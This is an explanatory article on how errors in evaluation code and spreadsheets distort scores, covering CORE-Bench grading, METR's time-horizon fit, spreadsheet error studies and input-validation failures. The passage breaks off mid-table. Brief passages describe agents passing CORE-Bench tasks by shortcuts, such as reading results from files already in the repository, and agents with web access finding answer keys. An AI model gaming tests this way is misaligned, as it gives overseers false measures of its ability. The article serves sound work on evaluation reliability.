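The hardest version of CORE-Bench has 45 tasks. In late November 2025 the researchers who run it published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a week later, Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported 95% for the same AI system. The increase had two unrelated causes, which the percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard make it possible to separate:

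| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95% |

The score rose from 42% to 78% because the scaffold changed, not the grading. The benchmark's team had built CORE-Agent to compare AI systems in the same scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, another researcher, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and it solved 16 more tasks. The 42% was not an implementation error, because it described how Opus 4.5 performed in CORE-Agent. It would mislead only a reader who took it as the most Opus 4.5 could do.

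The effect of changing the scaffold varies by model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. Kapoor does not know why Opus 4.5 behaved differently, but suggests that its developers may have tuned it to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back more capable AI systems. Nadgir and colleagues later tested a corrected version of the benchmark, on which Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a gap of about 8 points instead of 36. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the tasks had changed, but flaws in the original tasks may have accounted for some of the difference between the scaffolds.

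The rise from 78% to 95% came from grading. To allow for random variation, the team had run each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a fourth run. With three runs, the textbook interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the runs give 0.871, 0.873 and 0.875, the standard deviation is 0.002 and any answer between about 0.863 and 0.883 passes. But some papers' code involves no randomness. If all three runs give exactly 0.873, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an agent whose computer returns 0.8730000001 fails.

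Other tasks had questions with more than one reasonable reading, and the scorer accepted only one. The team read Opus 4.5's answers and marked eight tasks as correct. It removed a ninth because its data were no longer online. The published percentages imply a net gain of seven passes, so presumably one of the nine had already counted as a pass. Kapoor gives no score for CORE-Agent with the corrected grading, so it is unclear how much the faulty scorer lowered the original score of 42%.

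The team had not noticed these errors earlier because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new, so the scorer had few correct answers to wrongly reject. Similarly, JPMorgan's old and new value-at-risk methods agreed as long as the portfolio was small. A harness that has run for a year without complaints may not have received the outputs that would expose its faults, and a much stronger AI system is likely to produce some of them.

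The 95% may be too high. In December 2025 the team was looking for correct answers that the scorer had rejected, and correcting only those can raise a score but never lower it. Kwak described the same one-sided search at banks. Nadgir and colleagues later used an AI tool and their own reading to search the logs of passed tasks as well as failed ones. They found 15 tasks with errors, and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the result from a file already in the repository.

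Different kinds of scorers tend to err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic scorers, mostly about training AI systems. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites for code err mostly by passing wrong programs. AI judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. These tendencies are not reliable enough for someone checking the scores to decide which outputs to skip. One AI judge in the review rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2% of wrong ones, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found tests that reject working code.

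### An unintended term in the final formula

The last calculation before publication can introduce an error even if every pass and fail is right. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises its results as a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, the 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. METR runs each AI system several times on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

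p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, so a small β means a flat curve.

The fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Until March 2026, METR's program also subtracted β² from the quantity it was maximising. Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose, called regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce, but METR describes this one as a mistake. The penalty favoured small slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat.

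A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI system because METR has many tasks that such a system can do and few that it can't. None takes a human more than 30 hours. The results therefore hold the curve in place at moderate lengths, and the slope determines where it comes down to 50%. Suppose that an AI system succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and that the curve has to pass through that point. The formula then gives these horizons:

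| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 0.8 | 11.5 hours | 2.0 hours |

The effect on the 50% horizon reverses for a weak AI system, because most of its results are failures on tasks longer than its horizon. If it succeeds on 30% of four-minute tasks, reducing the slope from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers its 50% horizon from 1.7 minutes to 1.4. A real fit uses hundreds of results and won't pass exactly through any one point, but METR found the same pattern. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, tended to lower those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons of both.

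METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026 and said the fix "decreased recent models' 50% time horizon results by up to 20%". The old horizons were therefore up to 25% higher than the corrected ones. The error also made progress look slightly faster than it was, because it raised the measured horizons of recent systems more than those of early ones.

An error of 25% is hard to see in these results because the uncertainty is large. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A horizon 25% lower would still be well inside that interval. METR also estimates in the note that a different convention for measuring human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, so the mistake was about as large as a difference between two defensible methods.

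The interval could not have revealed the penalty in any case. METR calculates it by drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts and fitting the curve again to each sample. Every fit included the penalty, which therefore shifted the interval along with the estimate. A confidence interval of this kind shows how much the result depends on which tasks and attempts were in the data, assuming the formula is right. The harnesses in Zhao and colleagues' study that do quantify uncertainty have the same limitation wherever they repeat a faulty calculation on new samples.

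After finding one mistake, METR looked for others by fitting the results in about a dozen ways. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. One experiment gave a result that looks like a bug, though the code was working as designed. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Even a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without them it becomes steeper and reaches 50% sooner. A checker who saw a score fall after the results improved would be right to suspect an implementation error, and would have to work through the formula to rule one out.

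## How many errors to expect, and how much they move a score

METR and JPMorgan each found a serious error after publishing figures that depended on it, but these cases don't show how many faults to expect in code that nobody has examined. Researchers have been trying to measure error rates in spreadsheets since the 1980s. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for scoring code, so any estimate for a harness has to be based on rates for spreadsheets and ordinary software.

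### Rates in the laboratory and in real spreadsheets

In a typical laboratory study, people build a spreadsheet to solve a written problem with a known solution, so the researcher can find every wrong cell and calculate the cell error rate, the share of cells that contain an error. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports an average of 3.9% across 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone. He compares this with four large sets of industrial code inspections, in which programmers reading code found faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Panko thinks the figures are similar because people make mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of small mental tasks of this kind, whether they are writing, calculating or programming.

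Real spreadsheets are harder to study because they don't come with a correct answer. For *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008), Powell, Baker and Lawson trained students and recent graduates to inspect 50 spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. The auditors found errors in 47 of them, affecting 1.79% of the 270,722 formula cells.

The same researchers measured how much such errors matter in a smaller study, Powell, Lawson and Baker's *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008). Twenty-five people in five organisations each volunteered a spreadsheet they had built. Two auditors checked each one separately, then discussed every suspicious item with the spreadsheet's developer. They corrected the real errors and recorded how much the results changed. Of 381 suspicious items, 117 were errors, and 70 of those changed a number.

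The other 47 often had no effect because a formula pointed to the wrong cell, which happened to hold the same value as the right one. Such an error can change the result once either value changes, much as the flaws in CORE-Bench's scorer had little visible effect until AI systems began to produce more correct answers. Among the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed a result by less than 10% and four by more than 100%. The largest effect in dollars was $110.5 million.

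The errors were unevenly spread. Two spreadsheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117, while the five from a small consulting firm had none. Powell and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that important spreadsheets were no better built than others. A medical practice's staffing rota was nearly perfect, but a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions of dollars in tax were hard to understand and prone to error. Someone checking a harness therefore shouldn't assume that its developers took more care because a release decision depends on it.

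### What counts as an error, and as a cell

The landlord's rent forecast contains one error, the total that stops a row short. Its cell error rate could reasonably be stated as 11% (one of nine cells with numbers in them), 20% (one of five formula cells), or 50% (one of two unique formulas, because the four formulas that multiply a rent by 12 are copies of each other).

Copying also affects the count of errors. If the landlord had copied her faulty total across twelve columns, she would have made one mistake and produced twelve wrong cells. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, argues for counting such a mistake once. Powell and colleagues found 483 mistakes affecting 4,855 cells in their 50 spreadsheets. Counting each mistake once lowers the error rate from 1.79% of formula cells to 0.18%.

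Dividing by unique formulas raises the error rate again. Among spreadsheets with errors, the median number of errors was seven. The median number of unique formulas was 105 according to one software tool and 193 according to another. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that about 4% to 7% of unique formulas were wrong. The same audits can therefore support an error rate of 0.2%, 2% or 5%, depending on the denominator, and a reader can't tell from the rate alone which denominator was used.

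Auditors also disagree about whether a cell with the right value can be an error. The Tuck School of Business's *Auditing Protocol 8.1* (2006), which these audits followed, says it can. For example, a formula may contain a typed discount rate even though the spreadsheet has a cell for that rate. The result is correct until someone changes the cell but not the formula. Numbers typed into formulas account for 182 of the 483 mistakes, and excluding them lowers the error rate from 1.79% to 1.01% of formula cells. Similarly, harness code that divides by a typed 250 instead of counting the questions would work until someone removed a faulty question.

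The rate also depends on when the researcher counts the errors. In three experiments that recorded mistakes as people typed, 11% to 21% of cells had errors, but many of these were slips that people would have corrected before they finished.

### Why "90% of spreadsheets contain errors" is weaker than it sounds

Panko (2000) reported in *Spreadsheet Errors* that field audits from 1997 onwards found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets, and his later review gives a figure of 94% of 85. All the audits in the 2000 paper, including those before 1997, found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. But 273 of those spreadsheets came from a British tax audit that counted an error only if it was large enough to require an extra tax payment, so 24% is no better than 91% as a general estimate.

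Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, examined the seven studies behind another version of the claim, that 94% of 88 spreadsheets had errors and the average cell error rate was 5.2%. Three of the studies were unpublished, and most included little or no explanation of what counted as an error. The 5.2% average is based on 43 spreadsheets, 30 of them from a single study of project finance. That study's error rate of 6.9% was the share of unique formulas that auditors had queried in a first draft, and the drafts went through an average of six revisions before they were finished. The weighted average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3%.

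*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests that Powell and colleagues' audits of 50 spreadsheets may have missed errors, especially the kinds that software cannot find, because the auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each. The auditors also had no access to the developers, and sometimes accepted a suspicious formula because they could not be sure it was wrong. By contrast, the audits behind Panko's 94% figure took several days per spreadsheet.

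This criticism is fair, and 1.79% may well be too low. But auditors who cannot ask the developer can also count too many errors. In the study of 25 spreadsheets, more than two thirds of the suspicious items turned out to be poor practice or no problem at all.

The share of faulty spreadsheets depends heavily on how serious an error has to be:

| What the spreadsheet contains | Share of spreadsheets |
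|---|---|
| An error or risky practice, as judged by auditors alone | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| An error that the developer confirmed | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| A confirmed error that changed a number | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| A "show stopper" | About 5% |

The rows come from different samples, so the definition may not explain the whole drop. The 5% figure is the least well supported. Panko attributes it to field audits in general, and Powell and colleagues trace a similar number to interviews with consultants. Still, someone who hears that 90% of spreadsheets contain errors will probably imagine something closer to the last two rows than the first.

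### The chance of at least one error

Even a low error rate makes some error likely in a large spreadsheet. Suppose that each of its n unique formulas has a probability e of being wrong. Any one formula is then right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one formula makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the probability that all n are right is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one error is whatever remains:

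P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If each of 200 unique formulas independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.01, or two.

| Error rate | 40 formulas | 200 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8% | 33% | 86% |
| 1% | 33% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 70% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

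A finding that 90% of large spreadsheets contain an error is therefore compatible with very careful work. The high rate may be due as much to the spreadsheets' size as to the people who built them.

An experiment in Panko's 2000 paper allows a rough test of the formula. Students working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells, and 86% of their spreadsheets had at least one. The formula gives 86% if the task had about 42 cells where an error was possible. Groups of three doing the same task made errors in 1.0% of cells. For the same 42 cells, the formula predicts that 34% of the groups' spreadsheets would contain an error. In fact 27% did (4 of 15), which is reasonably close for such a small sample.

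Errors are less likely to be independent outside the laboratory. Someone who misunderstands a tax rule will get every formula that uses it wrong, and some developers are much more careful than others. If half of all spreadsheets had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 2%, the average would still be 1%. But with 200 formulas each, only 49% of spreadsheets would contain an error, compared with 87% if the rate were 1% everywhere. Powell and colleagues found that real errors are unevenly spread, so the formula probably overstates how many spreadsheets are faulty and understates how many errors the faulty ones contain.

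### What carries over to a harness

The inspection results suggest that people make mistakes at a similar rate in harness code and in formulas. But the inspection studies date from 1986 to 2006, and their rates may not hold for code written by an AI system. A line of code is also a different unit from a formula, because many lines in a harness handle logging or retries and cannot change a score unless they lose data.

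One objection to using spreadsheet error rates is that developers test their software and thousands of people may then use it, while a private spreadsheet gets neither kind of scrutiny. The evidence partly supports this. According to Panko, about a third of the effort in software development goes into formal testing, after which errors remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. Most of the spreadsheet developers Powell and colleagues interviewed did no testing as such. A harness of 3,700 lines, the size of Gilda and Gilda's, would have 70 to 137 faulty lines at the inspection rates and 4 to 11 at the rates after testing.

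But users fix only the errors they notice, and a believable wrong score is easy to miss. Scrutiny is also uneven, since thousands of people may run a harness's central code while only a few run the code that reads answers for an obscure benchmark. Even Hugging Face's public leaderboard used the faulty DROP scorer.

Many evaluations also use scripts that no outsider runs. The 57 projects that Zhao and colleagues included all had at least 500 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, and activity in the past year. An internal script that one person wrote for one evaluation is more like a private spreadsheet than like those projects.

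No published figure shows which rate applies. Zhao and colleagues found no earlier research that treated harnesses as software products, and their own study counts reported issues, not defects. Measuring a defect rate would require sampling scorers, having two people audit each one, confirming the errors with its maintainers, and rescoring stored outputs to see how much the results change. Powell and colleagues used a similar procedure on their 25 spreadsheets.

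Until then, a sensible guess is that 2% to 4% of lines contain an error in a new, untested script, and 0.1% to 0.3% in code with a thorough test suite and many users. A forty-line scoring script has a 55% chance of containing at least one error at a rate of 2%, and an 8% chance at 0.2%.

### From faulty code to a wrong score

The number of faults says little about how wrong a score is. That depends on how many outputs the scorer misjudges, and in which direction. Let t be the share of an AI system's outputs that are truly correct. The scorer fails a share f of the correct outputs (the false-fail rate) and passes a share g of the wrong ones (the false-pass rate). The observed score s is made up of the correct outputs that pass and the wrong outputs that pass:

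s = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)g

Suppose two AI systems both solve 80% of the tasks and the scorer never passes a wrong output, so g is zero. System A writes its answers in a form the scorer usually reads correctly, and system B does not.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct (t) | 80% | 80% |
| False-fail rate (f) | 2% | 10% |
| Observed score (s) | 78.4% | 72.0% |

The systems are equally good, but A appears to lead by 6.4 points. System B would have to solve 87.1% of the tasks to match A's score.

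A significance test would not reveal that the ranking is false. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.7 points if the results are independent, so a gap of 6.4 points would be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding tasks would make the false ranking look even more certain.

Real false-fail rates can differ this much between models. If Peter and colleagues' repaired code graded every French answer correctly and the old code passed no wrong ones, the old code's false-fail rate was 11% for GPT-5, whose score rose from 80 to 90 after the repair, and zero for DeepSeek R1.

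If f and g are the same for every AI system and add up to less than 1, a better system still gets a higher expected score, because the formula can be rearranged as s = g + t(1 − f − g). But the gaps between systems shrink. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It would give 60% to a system that is right half the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time, reducing a gap of 40 points to 24.

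The same judge would give exactly 75% to a system that is right 75% of the time, because it would wrongly fail 7.5% of the outputs and wrongly pass another 7.5%. A checker who compared only the total with a human-graded total would conclude that the judge was accurate, although it had misjudged 15% of the outputs. Finding these errors requires comparing the judge's grades with the human grades output by output.

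When f and g are known, solving the formula for t recovers the true success rate:

t = (s − g) / (1 − f − g)

For system B this gives 0.72 / 0.90, or 80%. In practice, people have to estimate f and g by grading a sample of outputs that the scorer has also judged. Lee and colleagues show how to carry the uncertainty from that sample into the corrected score.

Estimating f and g once and using them for every AI system is risky, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler compared two AI systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. In mathematics, their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but one AI judge's raw verdicts put the slightly better system 4.6 points behind.

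The denominator, 1 − f − g, is the scorer's pass rate on correct outputs minus its pass rate on wrong ones. In biology, the same judge passed Gemma's correct answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, while the difference for Qwen was 38 points. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any error in the estimates of f and g. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the difference was 30 points for one system and 60 for the other, and applying a shared correction to both gave a worse estimate of the gap between their scores than the raw scores did. Comparing two systems therefore requires a human-graded sample from each.

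### One bad task or one bad parser

The value of f depends largely on where the fault is in the code. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and the test for one of them rejects every correct solution. Every AI system that solves that task loses one pass, or 0.2 percentage points, so the fault can change the order only of systems that are almost tied.

Now suppose the fault is in a parser, the code that extracts the answer from every output, and that it misreads 10% of a system's correct answers. If the system solved 400 tasks, it loses 40 passes, or 8 points. A developer might fix either fault by changing one line, and an audit would count each as one defect, but the parser's fault lowers this system's score forty times as much. It can also affect AI systems unequally, as in the example of A and B. The parser is like a spreadsheet formula copied down 500 rows, where one mistake produces many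 wrong cells.

Faults in individual tasks can add up. OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems found about 49 whose tests required a particular implementation. An AI system that solved all 49 in some other way would lose about 9.8 points on the full benchmark of 500. Finding those faults required reviewing the problems individually, whereas a reviewer can check a parser once for the whole benchmark. When time is limited, it makes sense to start with the code that every output passes through.

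Reading failed outputs is a quick way to check whether the evaluation code wrongly fails some AI systems more often than others. On 500 tasks, system A would have 108 fails, 8 of them false, and system B would have 140, 40 of them false. A checker who read 50 random fails from each system would expect to find about 4 correct answers among A's and 14 among B's.

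## Validating what goes into the calculation

Reading failed outputs exposes a fault only after the harness has run. In input validation, the checker compares the data with a written expectation before the calculation uses them. This takes little effort, yet missing validation accounts for 17.2% of the issues that Zhao and colleagues classified. Here are seven checks, first for the landlord's rent forecast and then for a harness.

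| Check | Landlord's spreadsheet | Evaluation harness |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Each rent is a number, not text | Each reference answer has the form the scorer expects, such as a whole number |
| Range | No rent is below 500 or above 2,000 | The limit on output length lets the AI system finish |
| Unit | Rents are monthly, not weekly | A time limit is in seconds if the code expects seconds |
| Date | The rents are those for next year | The AI system is the dated release that the results will name |
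| Count | Four flats have four rents | The harness loads 500 tasks and stores 500 results |
| Completeness | No rent is blank | No question, reference answer or response is empty |
| Version | The rents come from the current tenancy agreements | The dataset and the prompt template are the intended ones |

The expected value in a check should come from a source independent of the data. If a benchmark's documentation lists 500 tasks, the code should check that it loaded 500. If the code instead gets the expected number by counting the tasks in the file, it will accept a file that is missing 20 of them. When a check fails, the code should stop and report which record caused the failure, not fill in a zero and continue.

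### A date one month late

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, runs the country's sovereign wealth fund. The finance ministry judges the fund's return against a reference index, a list of investments with a weight for each. NBIM calculates some of the bond weights itself, and in February 2023 found it had been using data from the wrong date.

A letter from the central bank to the ministry, Norges Bank's *Statens pensjonsfond utland — Referanseindeksen for obligasjonsporteføljen* (2023), explains the error. Each country's government bonds receive an adjustment factor, calculated from the size of the country's economy and the market value of its bonds. NBIM sets the factors once a year, and they take effect on 1 December, when the data company Bloomberg updates its figures for the size of each economy. However, the ministry's rules require market values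 from 1 November. NBIM used that date in 2019 and 2020 but used 1 December in 2021 and 2022.

Thorne and Collins describe this as an incorrectly entered date that cost about $92 million. But a typing error seems unlikely to explain both years. Someone may have misremembered the rule, or copied the previous year's setting the second time.

Over about 14 months, NBIM's index returned only 0.7 basis points (0.007 percentage points) less than the correct one. If that applies to the whole fund, worth about 12.4 trillion kroner at the end of 2022, it comes to roughly 870 million kroner. NBIM's *Key figures* reports a financial impact of 1.2 billion kroner from all the fund's operational incidents in 2023 and attributes most of it to this error. Five lesser incidents account for 221 million, which leaves at most about 980 million for this error, or $92 million at around 10.6 kroner to the dollar.

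Norges Bank noticed the error on 9 February 2023, the day after its board approved the fund's annual report. The letter does not explain how the bank noticed it. The auditor considered the effect on the accounts immaterial, but the *Report for 2023* (2024) by Norges Bank's Supervisory Council records a material breach of the fund's mandate.

A type check would have accepted 1 December because it is a valid date, and so would a range check for dates in the last quarter of the year. The market values would have looked normal too, since a country's share of the bond market seldom changes much in a month. Comparing the settings with the previous year's would have caught the error in 2021 but not in 2022, when the settings had the same wrong date as the year before. A check based on the rule would work in either year. It would subtract one month from the date of Bloomberg's update and stop the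 calculation if the market data had any other date. Better still, the code can calculate the date from the rule, so nobody has to type it.

A benchmark's rules determine some of the values that people enter into a harness by hand, such as a time limit or the number of attempts per task. Copying the configuration from the last run also copies any errors in it.

### The cases that did not fit

In autumn 2020, commercial laboratories sent Public Health England their Covid test results as text files. An automatic process copied the results into Excel templates, and the data was then passed to the contact tracers and added to the government's daily totals. The BBC article *Excel: Why using Microsoft's tool caused Covid-19 results to be lost* (2020) explains that the agency's developers had picked an old file format that held about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a template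 could hold only about 1,400 cases. The process left out any further cases without an error message.

Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that the daily totals for 25 September to 2 October omitted 15,841 cases. None of the totals looked impossible. The Eclectic Light Company's *How do you lose 16,000 cases of Covid-19?* (2020) notes that the daily figure first passed 6,500 on 24 September, then hardly moved for a week, peaking at about 7,000. The previous record was 6,201, so a range check would, if anything, have flagged the figures as too high.

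A count check would have compared the number of cases in the laboratories' files with the number that reached the central system. Times and Star's *Glitch meant almost 16,000 Covid-19 cases went unreported* says that the government reported 6,968 cases on 2 October and left out 4,786. The total should have been 11,754, so about 41% was missing. The agency split the results into smaller batches so that no template would fill up. That solves the immediate problem, but only a count check would reveal a batch that was still too big.

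The patients received their results as usual, but contact tracing started late. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, found that tracing typically finished six days after the test for the affected cases, compared with three days for others. An earlier modelling study had suggested 30% to 40% more deaths, but Findlater and colleagues found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths among the contacts. They did find some evidence of extra infections outside the household, and deaths were too rare to rule out a small effect.

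Most of the missing cases were from the last few days of the period, when there were more cases to report, so the fault flattened the curve when it should have been rising. A limit on output length distorts an evaluation in a similar way, because it cuts off the longest responses, which may well be answers to the hardest questions.

### From the prompt to the provider's reply

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and implementing it takes little more than a prompt and a way of reading the chosen letter. Even so, researchers at Epoch AI compared four public implementations for the group's Gradient Updates newsletter and found four different prompt templates and three default values for temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. They tried different prompts and temperatures with one AI system, gpt-oss, and its average scores ranged from 74% to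 80%. The differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

A mismatch between template and scorer could do more damage. Two of the four templates require the AI system to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter, while another requires only the letter. A scorer written for the first format may fail to extract answers given in the second. An evaluator can check for this by printing the complete prompt for one task exactly as the harness sends it and confirming that the scorer can read an answer in the required format.

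The prompt then goes to a provider, a company that runs the AI system on its own computers and offers access through an API, an interface for other programs. Epoch AI's researchers call bugs and instabilities at API providers the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new AI systems. This is a judgement from experience, since they did not count errors by cause. They also ran GPQA-Diamond on several openly available AI systems through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and every system's score varied with the provider.

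| What went wrong | What a checker can look for |
|---|---|
| The provider rejected calls because too many arrived at once | Failed calls, counted separately from wrong answers |
| The response came back empty or broke off early | Empty responses, and responses with no final answer |
| The provider allowed fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than it advertised | Many responses that stop at the same length |
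| The call took longer than ten minutes | Timeouts, with the time each one took |
| The provider never received the setting for how much reasoning to do | Scores that stay the same when the setting changes |

The last fault affected gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service, which the researchers reached through the intermediary OpenRouter. The model performed equally well at low, medium and high reasoning effort because the setting never reached it. The harness's configuration file would have shown the right value each time, so checking the settings must also include some evidence of what the provider did with them.

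Occasionally a response reaches the token limit because the AI system keeps repeating part of it, which is a real failure by the system and not the provider's fault. But if the limit is lower than the system needs for ordinary reasoning, the harness measures the limit rather than the system's ability. The largest version of gpt-oss needed more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI's researchers excluded providers that could not supply that many. Someone planning an evaluation can check how long responses get by first running a few of the hardest tasks with the highest limit available.

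### Twenty tasks without a result

Suppose that a harness runs 500 tasks, of which 310 pass, 170 fail and 20 time out. The score depends on what happens to the 20:

| Treatment of the timeouts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 310 / 500 | 62.0% |
| Drop them | 310 / 480 | 64.6% |
| Count them as passes, to find the upper limit | 330 / 500 | 66.0% |

A timeout should count as a failure if the time limit is part of the task and the AI system used up the time. Someone who needs an answer within an hour can't use one that takes three. But if the provider's server never replied, the timeout isn't evidence about the AI system's ability, and the harness should run the task again.

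If a rerun is impossible, the tasks can be dropped instead. This assumes that the AI system would have passed the missing tasks at the same rate as the others, or about 13 of the 20. That is reasonable if a network failure interrupted 20 tasks at random, but too generous if the system timed out because the tasks were hard.

Epoch AI handles failed calls differently depending on the purpose of the evaluation. In the comparison of providers, it retried each failed call up to three times and then scored it as a failure, because the providers' reliability was part of what it wanted to measure. For its public Benchmarking Hub, it makes sure no errors remain before it reports a score, except in what it calls pathological cases.

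The harness also needs a rule for when to retry a task. If it reruns every timeout, including those where the AI system was slow, it gives the system a second attempt at hard tasks. The log should record what caused each timeout, although the cause can be disputed, as with the CORE-Bench task where Claude Opus 4.6 lost time because the harness's folder path was too long.

Developers have to write the rule down before the run because it can decide which system wins. A second AI system that passes 315 of the same 500 tasks, fails 185 and never times out would score 63.0% under either rule. It would beat the first system by one point if timeouts count as failures, and lose by 1.6 points if the harness drops them. Developers who see both results before choosing a rule will find good arguments for the one that gives the result they want, and may sincerely believe them.

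Publishing the counts lets readers apply a different rule. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a system passed 330 of those 477, its score would be 69.2%. Readers would need those counts to work out that its score on all 500 could be anything from 66.0%, if it failed the other 23, to 70.6%, if it passed them all.

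### Plausible values and wrong answer keys

If the landlord types 1,500 for a rent of 1,050, the entry passes the checks because it is a number, lies between 500 and 2,000, and completes the list of four. Narrowing the range to between 900 and 1,100 would catch the mistake but also reject a genuine increase to 1,150. She can confirm the rent only by comparing the entry with the tenancy agreement.

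A benchmark's answer key has the same weakness. A wrong answer in the key is usually a number or a letter like the others, so it passes every check in the first table. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that incorrect labels in benchmarks distort rankings.

Wrong reference answers account for a larger share of failures as AI systems improve. Suppose that 30 of 500 reference answers are wrong, that they are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, and that no system's mistakes match them. A system that answers half the questions correctly is marked wrong on 265, only 15 of them because of errors in the key. A system that answers 98% correctly is marked wrong on about 39, and about 29 of those, or three quarters, are due to the key. When two systems this strong are compared, most of their recorded failures are disagreements with a faulty key.

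In this example, even a perfect system scores 94%. A higher score would be suspicious, because it would mean the system had reproduced some of the answer key's mistakes. It might have seen the key during training or found it during the test. Epoch AI's researchers warn that an agent with web access can sometimes find the original dataset.

A checker can look for wrong reference answers without rechecking all 500 by starting with the questions on which several strong systems agree with each other but not with the key. An expert should then answer those questions without seeing either answer, since the systems may all be making the same mistake. The expert should also answer a random sample of the questions on which the systems matched the key, or the search will be as one-sided as the first correction of CORE-Bench.

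## Consistency checks and tests with known answers

Rechecking an answer key requires an expert, but anyone can spot an error that makes two figures differ when they should match. Financial modellers build checks for such mismatches into their spreadsheets, and these checks rerun at every recalculation.

### Totals that must agree

The best-known consistency check uses the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and what is left for the owners (equity). Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, so a company with assets of 500 and debts of 300 has equity of 200. If the spreadsheet calculates all three separately, a mistake in one of them will usually make the two sides unequal.

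*Self-Checks In Spreadsheets* (Colver, 2010) warns that checking whether a balance sheet balances is useless if one item is calculated as the balancing figure. Suppose the spreadsheet calculates equity as assets minus liabilities, liabilities are 300, and an error reduces assets to 450. Equity falls to 150 and the sheet still balances. Colver, whose firm Operis builds and audits financial models for large projects, was surprised to find well-known American business schools teaching this shortcut.

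Most spreadsheets have no balance sheet, but many have a table with totals in both directions. Here is the landlord's correct forecast, split into half-years:

| Flat (monthly rent) | January–June | July–December | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (900) | 5,400 | 5,400 | 10,800 |
| 2 (1,100) | 6,600 | 6,600 | 13,200 |
| 3 (950) | 5,700 | 5,700 | 11,400 |
| 4 (1,050) | 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| Total | 24,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 |

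The two half-year totals must add up to the same amount as the four yearly figures on the right. Three different mistakes have these effects:

| Mistake | Sum of half-year totals | Sum of yearly figures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half-year totals leave out flat 4 | 35,400 | 48,000 | 12,600 |
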